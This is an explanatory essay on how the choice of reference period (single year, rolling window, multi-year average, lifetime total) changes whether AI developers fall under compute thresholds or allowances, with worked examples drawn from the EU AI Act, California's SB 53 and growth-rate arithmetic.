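# Reference periods for compute thresholds and allowances in AI regulation

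## Compute, thresholds, allowances and reference periods

In AI regulation, a reference period is the time over which a regulator adds up or averages computing power before applying a rule to it. The period might be one calendar year, the preceding 36 months, several years averaged together, or the whole life of an AI model or of the company that builds it. Leading AI companies have increased their use of computing power several-fold within a single year, so a company can be well below a limit under one of these periods and far above the same limit under another. Anyone drafting or judging such a rule has to settle the period as well as the number.

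### Training compute

"Compute" can mean computer hardware or the work that the hardware does. Rules on AI models mostly concern the work, which is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

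A simple product gives the total. The version below follows Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, typically 20 to 60 per cent. If 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is six times the 10²⁵ threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and about 60 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, lists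 the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for newer models.

Time is already one of the four factors. A law does not need to specify the period for a single training run, because the run has a beginning and an end. But a company trains, tests and serves models continuously, so the amount of compute it has used has no definite value until someone fixes a starting date.

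### The case for and against counting compute

Regulators count compute mainly because it correlates with what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in training and the size of a model's prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. Compute can also be estimated earlier than abilities can be tested, since testing requires a model. A large run ties up thousands of expensive chips, so companies plan it carefully, and Heim and Koessler point out that they can estimate its compute before training starts. A high threshold also leaves universities and small firms alone, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million in chip rental and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

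Outsiders can also check compute use, at least in principle. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, and that a handful of firms dominate key steps in making those chips. Authorities can therefore detect the activity, measure it and, if necessary, deny someone the hardware. It is much harder to do this with data or algorithms.

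Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from outside the company in two ways, using electrical power and reported cloud spending. For the end of 2025, the results were close, at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips based on power and 1.64 million based on spending. For the end of 2024, they were 384,000 and 506,000, about a third apart. This evidence covers only one company, but the gap suggests some caution about rules that depend on reconstructing earlier years. Official practice lags behind these outside checks. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and no jurisdiction it examines has an independent technical means of verifying them.

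The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is only a rough proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour such thresholds, concede that compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with danger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor with a smaller final training run, because the company had put its effort into newer techniques applied after the initial training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that some models now do better simply because they compute for longer when answering a question, and that this work, called inference, does not appear in a training total. Every regime surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) bases its duties on training compute, not inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan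 would rather regulate companies than models, with a trigger such as a developer's annual spending on research or compute. A trigger based on annual spending would have a reference period of one year.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers would avoid compute thresholds altogether, while others would use them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk. Defenders of thresholds usually argue that they should act as a first filter, picking out models for a closer examination that then determines what the developer must do. This defence is weaker for a cap on compute, because the count itself determines how much a company may do.

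### Thresholds and allowances

A threshold is a level above which a duty applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives an example from American labour law, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping duties. A business that grows past that figure has to start keeping the records, but it can still sell as much as it likes.

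An allowance is a quantity that someone may use within a stated period, such as 20 gigabytes of mobile data a month. A customer who reaches 20 gigabytes has to pay more or wait for the next month.

Some proposals for international agreements contain a hybrid of a threshold and an allowance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes "regulated" thresholds, above which a training run needs a licence or monitoring, from "strict" thresholds, above which nobody may train. Four of the proposals it compares set strict thresholds, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A strict threshold caps the size of each run but not the number of runs, so a developer could carry out ten runs just below it in a year, whereas all ten would count towards an allowance.

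No country yet issues compute allowances, but several proposals describe them. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers can trade. To make compute a less rough proxy, independent evaluations would raise or lower the number of permits a developer needs per unit of compute. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances to reward efficiency, modelled on emissions schemes that issue allowances annually. In a scenario quoted in the forum post *Plan A by AI 2040*, countries agree to limit growth in their total compute production to a factor of four a year.

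An allowance scheme also needs a way to divide the total among companies. Grandfathering gives out allowances in proportion to past use. In Bornstein and Bedi's notation, a company receives A = γ × H, where H is its historical use and γ is a fraction below one. Benchmarking multiplies a company's output by a standard rate of resource use, so inefficient companies get no extra allowances. Suppose two steelworks each make 100 tonnes of steel, one emitting 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the other 120. Grandfathering with γ at 0.9 gives them allowances for 180 and 108 tonnes, so the dirtier plant gets more. A benchmark of 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel gives each plant 150, which leaves the cleaner one with 30 to sell.

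Banking is saving unused allowances for a later period, as some phone contracts carry leftover data into the next month. Borrowing is using a later period's allowances early.

### Base periods and accounting periods

"Reference period" can mean either a base period or an accounting period, and a drafter has to distinguish the two. The base period is the past period whose figures determine the size of someone's allowance. The accounting period is the period over which a regulator adds up use and compares the total with a threshold or an allowance.

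Suppose a water company limits each household during a drought to 80 per cent of its average monthly consumption in 2022. The base period is the year 2022, and the accounting period is a month. A family that spent half of 2022 abroad will get a very small ration, and a longer base period would have helped it. A family that fills a paddling pool one weekend might exceed a daily limit but stay within a monthly one, so the length of the accounting period matters to it. Grandfathered allowances need both periods, whereas a threshold ordinarily needs only an accounting period, like the year in the labour-law example.

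### The menu of periods

Six kinds of period recur in laws and proposals, and any of them can apply to compute:

- A single year, usually a calendar or financial year.
- A rolling window, which has a fixed length and moves forward, such as the preceding 36 months. A training run that lasts from November to February falls into two calendar years, but some 12-month rolling window will contain all of it.
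- A multi-year average, the total for several years divided by their number.
- The best year, or the average of the best several years, chosen from a longer record.
- A lifetime total, all the compute used since a model or developer began.
- A lifetime average, that total divided by the years elapsed.

A hypothetical developer shows how much the answers can differ. In its first six years it uses 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 184 units of compute, where one unit is 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth is steep but realistic, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In the sixth year the developer rents some of its chips to other companies, as SpaceX has begun to do, and its own use falls. The figures cover experiments as well as the training of released models. Including experiments matters a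 lot because *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs made up only about 10 to 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at three companies.

The table shows the result of applying each period at the end of year six and compares it with a threshold of 200 units. Where the result is a yearly figure, the table also gives a grandfathered allowance of 90 per cent of that figure.

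| Period | Calculation | Result | Above 200? | Yearly allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single year (latest) | 184 | 184 | No | 166 |
| Rolling window, 36 months | 64 + 256 + 184 | 504 | Yes | n/a |
| Three-year average | 504 ÷ 3 | 168 | No | 151 |
| Best year | 256 | 256 | Yes | 230 |
| Best two years, averaged | (256 + 184) ÷ 2 | 220 | Yes | 198 |
| Lifetime total | Sum of all six years | 525 | Yes | n/a |
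| Lifetime average | 525 ÷ 6 | 87.5 | No | 79 |

With a threshold of 200, the developer is in scope under four of the seven measures. The largest allowance is nearly three times the smallest. An allowance based on the developer's best year would be a quarter more than it now uses, while one based on its lifetime average would force it to cut its use by more than half.

Scale alone explains part of this spread. A sensible drafter who chose a 36-month total would raise the threshold above 200. At 600, the test is identical to an average of 200 a year, and the developer drops out of scope. No single adjustment does the same for the lifetime measures, because the divisor depends on the developer's age. A newcomer that started this year and has also used 184 units has a lifetime total about a third of the older developer's, but a lifetime average more than twice as high. For the same current use,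 a lifetime total is stricter for old companies and a lifetime average is stricter for young ones.

### Evidence on the choice of period

Few authors have argued over which of these periods suits a rule on AI compute. The literature on counting compute is mostly about what to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sets out seven principles for such counts, but none specifies a period over which to add up a developer's use. Time appears only in minor details, such as a suggestion that developers should still count components they themselves released openly in roughly the previous six months. Christoph would cap compute "within a given period" but does not say how long the period should be.

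Any case for a particular period therefore has to rest on less direct evidence. Laws, bills and treaty proposals show which periods drafters have picked, but seldom why. Arithmetic shows how the choice of period matters when a quantity is growing. There is also a long record of governments choosing periods for other regulated quantities, including carbon emissions, ozone-depleting substances, fish catches and milk, and of firms adapting to those choices. None of those quantities grew nearly as fast as the training compute of leading language models, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so their history is a better guide to how firms and regulators behave than to how long a period for compute should be.

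## What is counted: one model over its life or one developer over a period

A regulator can keep a running total of compute for each model or each developer, or it can look at the capacity of the machines. This choice largely determines the reference period. A model's total can run from the start of its training, but a developer's total needs a period with set dates. A rule about machine capacity needs no reference period.

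### The European count

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Once the cumulative compute used to train such a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must then test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The word "cumulative" rules out a yearly count but does not specify when counting starts or what to include. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address both points. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

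In the Commission's view, a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run on a large body of data that builds its general abilities. It includes all the provider's later development of the model, before or after release, so a company cannot restart the count by giving an update a new version number. This view is in some tension with the Act itself. Recital 111, an explanatory passage, describes the compute total as covering work to improve the model "prior to deployment", whereas the Commission expects providers to track the total "throughout the model's entire lifecycle". A company whose model crossed the threshold only through updates after release could argue in court that those updates do not count.

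As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Its examples below show which compute counts and which does not.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters (its internal numbers) | Tests of the model, such as evaluations and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour |
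| Generating synthetic data (data that a model produces) that the public cannot access | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a method called distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during training |
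| | Experiments that help only by teaching researchers something |

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the developer discards the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 is included in the total. Compute can also be added to the total long after it was used. If a company trains a new model on private answers that an older model gave to customers, the rule on synthetic data would seem to count the compute used to generate those answers, even though its original purpose was to serve customers.

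A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total to within 30 per cent before the pre-training run starts, and to give notice then if the estimate is high enough. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. Erben and colleagues also propose notice when a developer commits resources to pre-training, though they think the rules should be clearer about how certain the developer has to be.

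Under the guidelines, a different company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. The European Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10²³ FLOP. The test is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

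This one-third test has no reference period, and it may need one. The guidelines refer to the compute "used for the modification" but do not specify whether a company that modifies the same model repeatedly should add its modifications together. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that makes three modifications of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each stays below the threshold every time, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds it.

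The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were on course to pass the threshold within months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, mainly covers other matters: it delays deadlines for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, and reduces paperwork for smaller companies.

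### The American clauses

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. The clause gives no dates, so this is also a count over the model's life. The clause does not mention synthetic data, which the European guidelines cover in detail.

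SB 53 covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed its threshold, so a company is in scope from the start of training if it already plans to use that much. The phrase also ties the compute to the company that used it, so the law seems not to cover a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's very large model. The drafting is not entirely clear, though, because the model's own total includes the original training run.

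The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, has almost the same clause but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing the model's parameters or adding a feature. This definition is poorly suited to counting compute, since releasing parameters takes almost none. A Commerce Department official could raise the 10²⁶ figure but not lower it, and would have to review it at least every two years. Both SB 53 and the bill also have company-size tests based on revenue over a stated period, and the bill uses spending over a stated period as well.

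### One model with three updates

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and updates it three times over the next two years. The table compares the model's running total with a rolling 12-month total. Amounts are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, and for simplicity each step happens on a single day.

| Step | Month | Compute added | Model's total | Preceding 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
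| Base model | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First update | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Second update | 15 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Third update | 24 | 1.5 | 11 | 3 |

The model passes the European threshold of 1 unit during its first run, and the developer should have notified the Commission before that run began. It passes the American figure of 10 units only with the third update, two years later. The rolling-window total peaks at 8 units and then falls to 3 when the model has had the most training. It falls because the window no longer includes the base run, although the model retains what it learnt from that run.

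The result depends heavily on how the developer carries out the last step. If it uses 8 units to train a new model from random parameters, the new model's count is 8. This holds even if the old model serves as the teacher, because the European guidelines leave out the compute used to train teachers and the American clauses do not mention it. If the developer instead uses the 8 units to continue training from the old model's parameters, the European count is 17.5.

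The third update could also come from another company. The update's 1.5 units are well below a third of 9.5, so that company would not normally become a provider under the European guidelines. The original developer's total would also exclude them, because it covers only training by the developer or on its behalf, so the 1.5 units would not count towards either company's threshold.

A model in continuous training raises a different difficulty. Erben and colleagues observe that frequent updates already make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. If a company gives a single model 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training every month for years, the model's total reaches 10²⁵ after five months and 10²⁶ after fifty. By then the model may be far behind newer ones, but its total can never fall back below either figure.

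European law gives providers limited ways to avoid or end a model's classification as a systemic risk. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard the European Commission expects to move over time. When giving notice, a provider can argue that its model falls short of this standard. The guidelines also provide for later reassessment, but only for models that the Commission itself has designated as a systemic risk. A drafter who expects models to last for many years should therefore include a way to end their classification, or a threshold that rises over time.

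Counting later updates can also make it harder for a developer to predict whether the law will cover it. A developer can estimate the compute for a single run in advance, but it may not know how many updates it will make over the following two years. Each year, starting by January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before they train or deploy a model that the law will cover them.

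### Counting back to September 2021

In 2023 a contributor to an online forum proposed a much more inclusive count, covering every computation in the "causal history" of a training run. This includes the computation behind the base model, any models that produced some of the training data, and whatever went into those models in turn. A developer can stop tracing when every remaining input is either random numbers or data that provably existed before September 2021. The contributor does not explain the date in detail, but the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 was mostly from before then, and text of that age contains very little written by language models.

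The proposal would apply two thresholds to this total. Inspectors would oversee runs above the lower one, and runs above the higher one would need exceptional permission. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, and a board of experts could lower them if someone discovered a way to train models with less compute. Lower-precision arithmetic would count for less, with a 4-bit multiplication counted as 0.7 of a standard FLOP and a 64-bit multiplication as 1.33.

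Such a count would stop developers from resetting the total through distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. If a teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its student 3 × 10²⁴, the student's causal history comes to at least 5.3 × 10²⁵. Under the European guidelines, the student's total stays below 10²⁵ FLOP unless the developer uses a great deal of compute to generate the teacher's outputs.

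The public internet now contains a lot of text from large models. Taken literally, the rule would therefore add the compute behind those models to the total of almost anyone who trains on recent web pages, including a university with a small model. Most new models would then have enormous totals, and the count would do little to distinguish them. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. A causal count is even less suited to an allowance, because if ten student models were trained on one teacher model's outputs, the regulator would deduct the teacher's compute ten times.

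### Does the total track ability?

The case for counting compute over a model's whole life is that training accumulates. A model trained in 2026 still has its abilities in 2028, so a rule that dropped the 2026 compute would understate the training behind them. On this view, no calendar window suits a threshold for models, and I find no good answer to this objection in the literature.

 It does assume, however, that the total is a good guide to ability, and that has become less true.

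When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Developers have since put much more compute into post-training, which follows pre-training, especially into reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 77 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, which Epoch AI thinks is its base model. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. For R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent.

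An operation used for reasoning training can thus add far more ability than one used for further pre-training, but a plain sum counts them equally. Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. That growth was enough to change what the total measures, though it could not last long, since reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute needs only one tenfold increase to match it.

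If more of a model's ability comes from later training, it matters more to keep counting compute after the first run, so none of this evidence supports a calendar window. The evidence better supports giving some operations extra weight, or testing models directly once they pass a threshold.

Unlike training, inference (running the model to answer questions) does not change the model's parameters, so a lifetime total that included it would largely measure how much the model is used. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that it processes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and handles 10 trillion tokens a day performs about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Its total would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in fifty days without the model becoming any more capable. A rule on inference therefore has to set its limit per answer or per period.

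Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best proxy available before a model's release, and judge that other metrics do worse on the qualities a regulator needs. Their study was written for the EU's Joint Research Centre but gives their own views, not the Centre's. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of ability. The threshold would therefore have to change over time, because every major release changes which models are in that group. The study also treats the difficulty of defining the compute total as a weakness of regulating models at all. Epoch AI lists rules for whole organisations among the alternatives, but the two sources are not independent, because Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the study, directs Epoch AI.

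### Counting by developer

A developer-level count adds up the compute a company uses within a stated period, across all its models. It can identify heavy compute use by a company that trains many mid-sized models. Twelve runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one year would each stay below 10²⁶ FLOP but would total 1.08 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A count of one developer's compute over a period can also include experiments, which the European guidelines mostly exclude. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 10 to 23 per cent of spending on research and development compute. If operations are divided in roughly the same proportions as spending, a company whose only final run took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have used between 2.2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on research and development as a whole.

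Developers also use compute for inference. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with some $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Applying Denain and Wu's range to the $5 billion gives $0.5 billion to $1.15 billion for final runs, or 7 to 16 per cent of the total. The split may well have changed since then, and it will differ for a company with fewer customers. Even so, a rule that counts only final runs probably covers a small fraction of a leading developer's compute.

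Counting by developer avoids several of the problems above. Nobody has to decide where one model ends and the next begins, or whether a teacher model's compute counts toward its student model, because each operation counts once, for the company that performed it. That makes it a much better basis for an allowance. A company can also work out last year's total before starting a new run, so it knows early whether a threshold applies to it.

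A developer's total compute over a period is less closely connected with danger than the compute used for one model, because a hundred small, harmless models can add up to the same figure as one very powerful model. The drafter also has to decide whether to include inference. Including it brings in companies that serve a modest model to many people, but leaving it out means separating it from training, which is awkward because in reinforcement learning a model generates many answers and then learns from them. A reasonable compromise is to count all compute used for research and development, including the compute models use to generate answers during training, and to leave out compute used to answer customers.

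### Counting capacity

Executive Order 14110, the revoked US order of 2023, had a threshold for computing clusters as well as one for models. It covered clusters in a single data centre with machines connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government.

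A limit of 10²⁰ operations per second is a limit on speed, so the government did not have to add up operations, and the owner of a cluster that fast would have to report it even if it were idle. The limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days and 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year.

Capacity is easier to observe than use, and an owner cannot lower it by moving a run from December to January. But capacity doesn't show whether a cluster trains models, serves customers or forecasts the weather. An owner could also build two clusters of 60,000 chips at separate sites and report neither, although together they could do more training than one reportable cluster. A capacity test works well for identifying where large-scale training could take place, but a regulator still has to measure use over some period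 to find out how much compute a developer has used.

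## What fast growth does to one-year, multi-year and lifetime figures

If a developer uses the same amount of compute every year, its five-year average equals its latest year's use, so a drafter could choose either. The faster its use grows, the further the average falls below the latest year's use. At the growth rates of leading AI companies, the average is about a quarter of the latest year's use.

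### The growth formula

Let g be the factor by which annual use grows, so that g = 4 means fourfold growth each year. If a developer used U in the latest year, it used U/g the year before, U/g² the year before that, and so on. Its total for the last T years is U × S, where

S = 1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/gᵀ⁻¹

Multiplying S by 1/g moves every term one place along. Subtracting the result from S therefore cancels everything except the two ends, which leaves S − S/g = 1 − g⁻ᵀ. Solving for S and dividing by the number of years gives

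average of the last T years ÷ latest year = (1 − g⁻ᵀ) / (T × (1 − 1/g))

The hypothetical developer from the first section used 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 units in its first five years. At the end of the fifth year, its three-year average is 112 units and its five-year average is 68.2. Its five-year total is 341, only a third more than its use in the latest year. If its use had grown by 20 per cent a year instead, the five-year average would be about 72 per cent of the latest year's use.

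The formula also covers lifetime figures. As T increases, g⁻ᵀ shrinks towards zero and S approaches g/(g − 1), which is 1.33 when g is 4 and 6 when g is 1.2. At fourfold growth, a company's lifetime total therefore never exceeds its latest year's use by more than a third. Its lifetime average keeps falling relative to the latest year's use, because the number of years grows while the early years add almost nothing to the total. After ten years, the average is 13 per cent of the latest year's use.

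The table gives results for several growth rates. The last two columns compare each five-year figure with the single-year figure, using the same threshold for both.

| Growth factor g | Three-year average ÷ latest year | Five-year average ÷ latest year | Five-year total ÷ latest year | Five-year total crosses earlier by | Five-year average crosses later by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 84% | 72% | 3.59 | 7.0 years | 1.8 years |
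| 2.5 | 52% | 33% | 1.65 | 6.6 months | 14.5 months |
| 3 | 48% | 30% | 1.49 | 4.4 months | 13.2 months |
| 4 | 44% | 27% | 1.33 | 2.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 1.25 | 1.7 months | 10.3 months |

### Crossing a threshold

If use grows fourfold a year, the five-year total is 1.33 times the latest year's use. The total therefore reaches any threshold 0.21 years before the one-year figure does, because use takes that long to grow 1.33-fold (ln 1.33 ÷ ln 4). The five-year average reaches the threshold 0.95 years after the one-year figure, when use has grown by a further factor of 3.75.

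When growth is slow, a five-year total and a single-year figure are very different tests. If a company's compute use grows 20 per cent a year, its five-year total crosses a given threshold about seven years before its single-year figure does. If use grows fourfold a year, the gap is about ten weeks, and a regulator who looks only at year-end figures would usually see both cross in the same year. While growth is this fast, a rolling total intended to catch sustained use mostly reflects the latest year's use.

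When compute use grows quickly, even a short delay in the average lets a company far exceed the threshold. At fourfold annual growth, a company's latest year's use is 3.75 times the threshold by the time its five-year average reaches it. At 20 per cent growth, the delay is almost twice as long, but the latest year's use is only 1.4 times the threshold.

### When growth is not steady

These figures assume that use grows by the same factor every year. When growth slows, a fixed limit on a total or an average becomes stricter relative to current use. Suppose the developer above reaches 256 units in year five and then stays there. Over the next four years, its five-year average rises from 68 to 119, 170, 218 and finally 256, and its five-year total rises from 341 to 1,280. A threshold of 1,000 on the total would look generous in year five, when the developer is at about a third of it, but the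 developer would cross it in year eight without having increased its annual use.

Individual training runs are especially uneven. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT model took roughly a hundred times the training compute of its predecessor, until GPT-5's smaller run broke the pattern. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a hundredfold step every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. He thought a step every three years, which requires about fivefold annual growth, might be feasible. A developer on that schedule could use far more compute in one year than in either of the next two, so its single-year figures would rise and fall sharply. A three-year average would smooth out this cycle, an advantage that the formula does not capture.

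### Current growth rates

The right value of g depends on what the rule counts. Epoch AI estimates annual growth in training compute at fivefold for leading language models, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six, and at 4.4-fold for AI models since 2010. A drafter setting a threshold for models should therefore take g to be between 4 and 5.

The best-supported figure for growth in a developer's total compute is about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate in 2024 and 2025, although the electrical power behind it only tripled each year because newer chips do more work per watt. If a company keeps its chips equally busy, its annual compute use grows at the same rate as its capacity. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected roughly another fourfold increase in 2026 for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

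Spending figures are more recent but measure growth in compute less directly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, so compute may be growing faster than spending. But chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

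A rule for a whole country or the world needs a lower growth figure. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a jump of about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's stock because they have taken a larger share of it.

Companies cannot increase their compute faster than the world total for long. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that together have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute grow a third faster than the total and reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their growth must fall to the world's rate unless chip production speeds up. Maintaining fourfold annual growth would then mean more than doubling capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

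The largest training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth would slow to 3.6-fold, though developers could respond by using more chips. A rule meant to last a decade should therefore still work at a g of 2 or 3.

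### Indexing

Indexing removes the gap between an average and current use by scaling up the older years before averaging them. With g = 4, the developer's five figures become 1 × 256, 4 × 64, 16 × 16, 64 × 4 and 256 × 1. Each equals 256, so their average does too. US Social Security similarly scales up a worker's early earnings in line with later growth in average wages.

The regulator has to decide whose growth rate to use for indexing. If it uses the developer's own, every indexed year equals the latest year, so indexing adds nothing. An industry-wide rate is more informative. Using it amounts to averaging the developer's share of the industry's compute over several years and applying that share to the industry's current total. Suppose a developer with uneven growth used 2, 4, 8, 64 and 256 units while the industry grew fourfold a year. Its indexed figures are 512, 256, 128, 256 and 256,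 which average 282, compared with a plain average of 67. The indexed average reflects both the strong first year and the weak third year, whereas the plain average depends almost entirely on the last two years.

Indexing makes the average more sensitive to errors in old records. A 30 per cent error in the first year's records changes an indexed average by 6 per cent but a plain average by less than 0.1 per cent, because that year contributes very little to the plain average.

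An error in the index itself does much more damage. If a regulator scales by a factor h when actual growth is g, the ratio of the indexed average to the latest year follows the same formula with g/h in place of g. With actual growth of 4 and an index of 5, both within Epoch AI's confidence interval for training compute, a five-year indexed average is 64 per cent above the latest year's use. If growth slows to 2.5 while the law still prescribes 4, the average is more than three times the latest year's use. Writing a growth rate permanently into a statute is therefore dangerous. It is safer to have a statistical body recalculate the index each year from measured compute, but that requires data that developers now mostly keep private.

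### How many models a fixed threshold catches

Growth also makes thresholds on individual models outdated. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they increase tenfold relative to a fixed threshold every 17 months. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two models above an older threshold of 10²³ FLOP in 2017, 32 in 2022 and 127 in 2024, with 94 more that had probably passed it.

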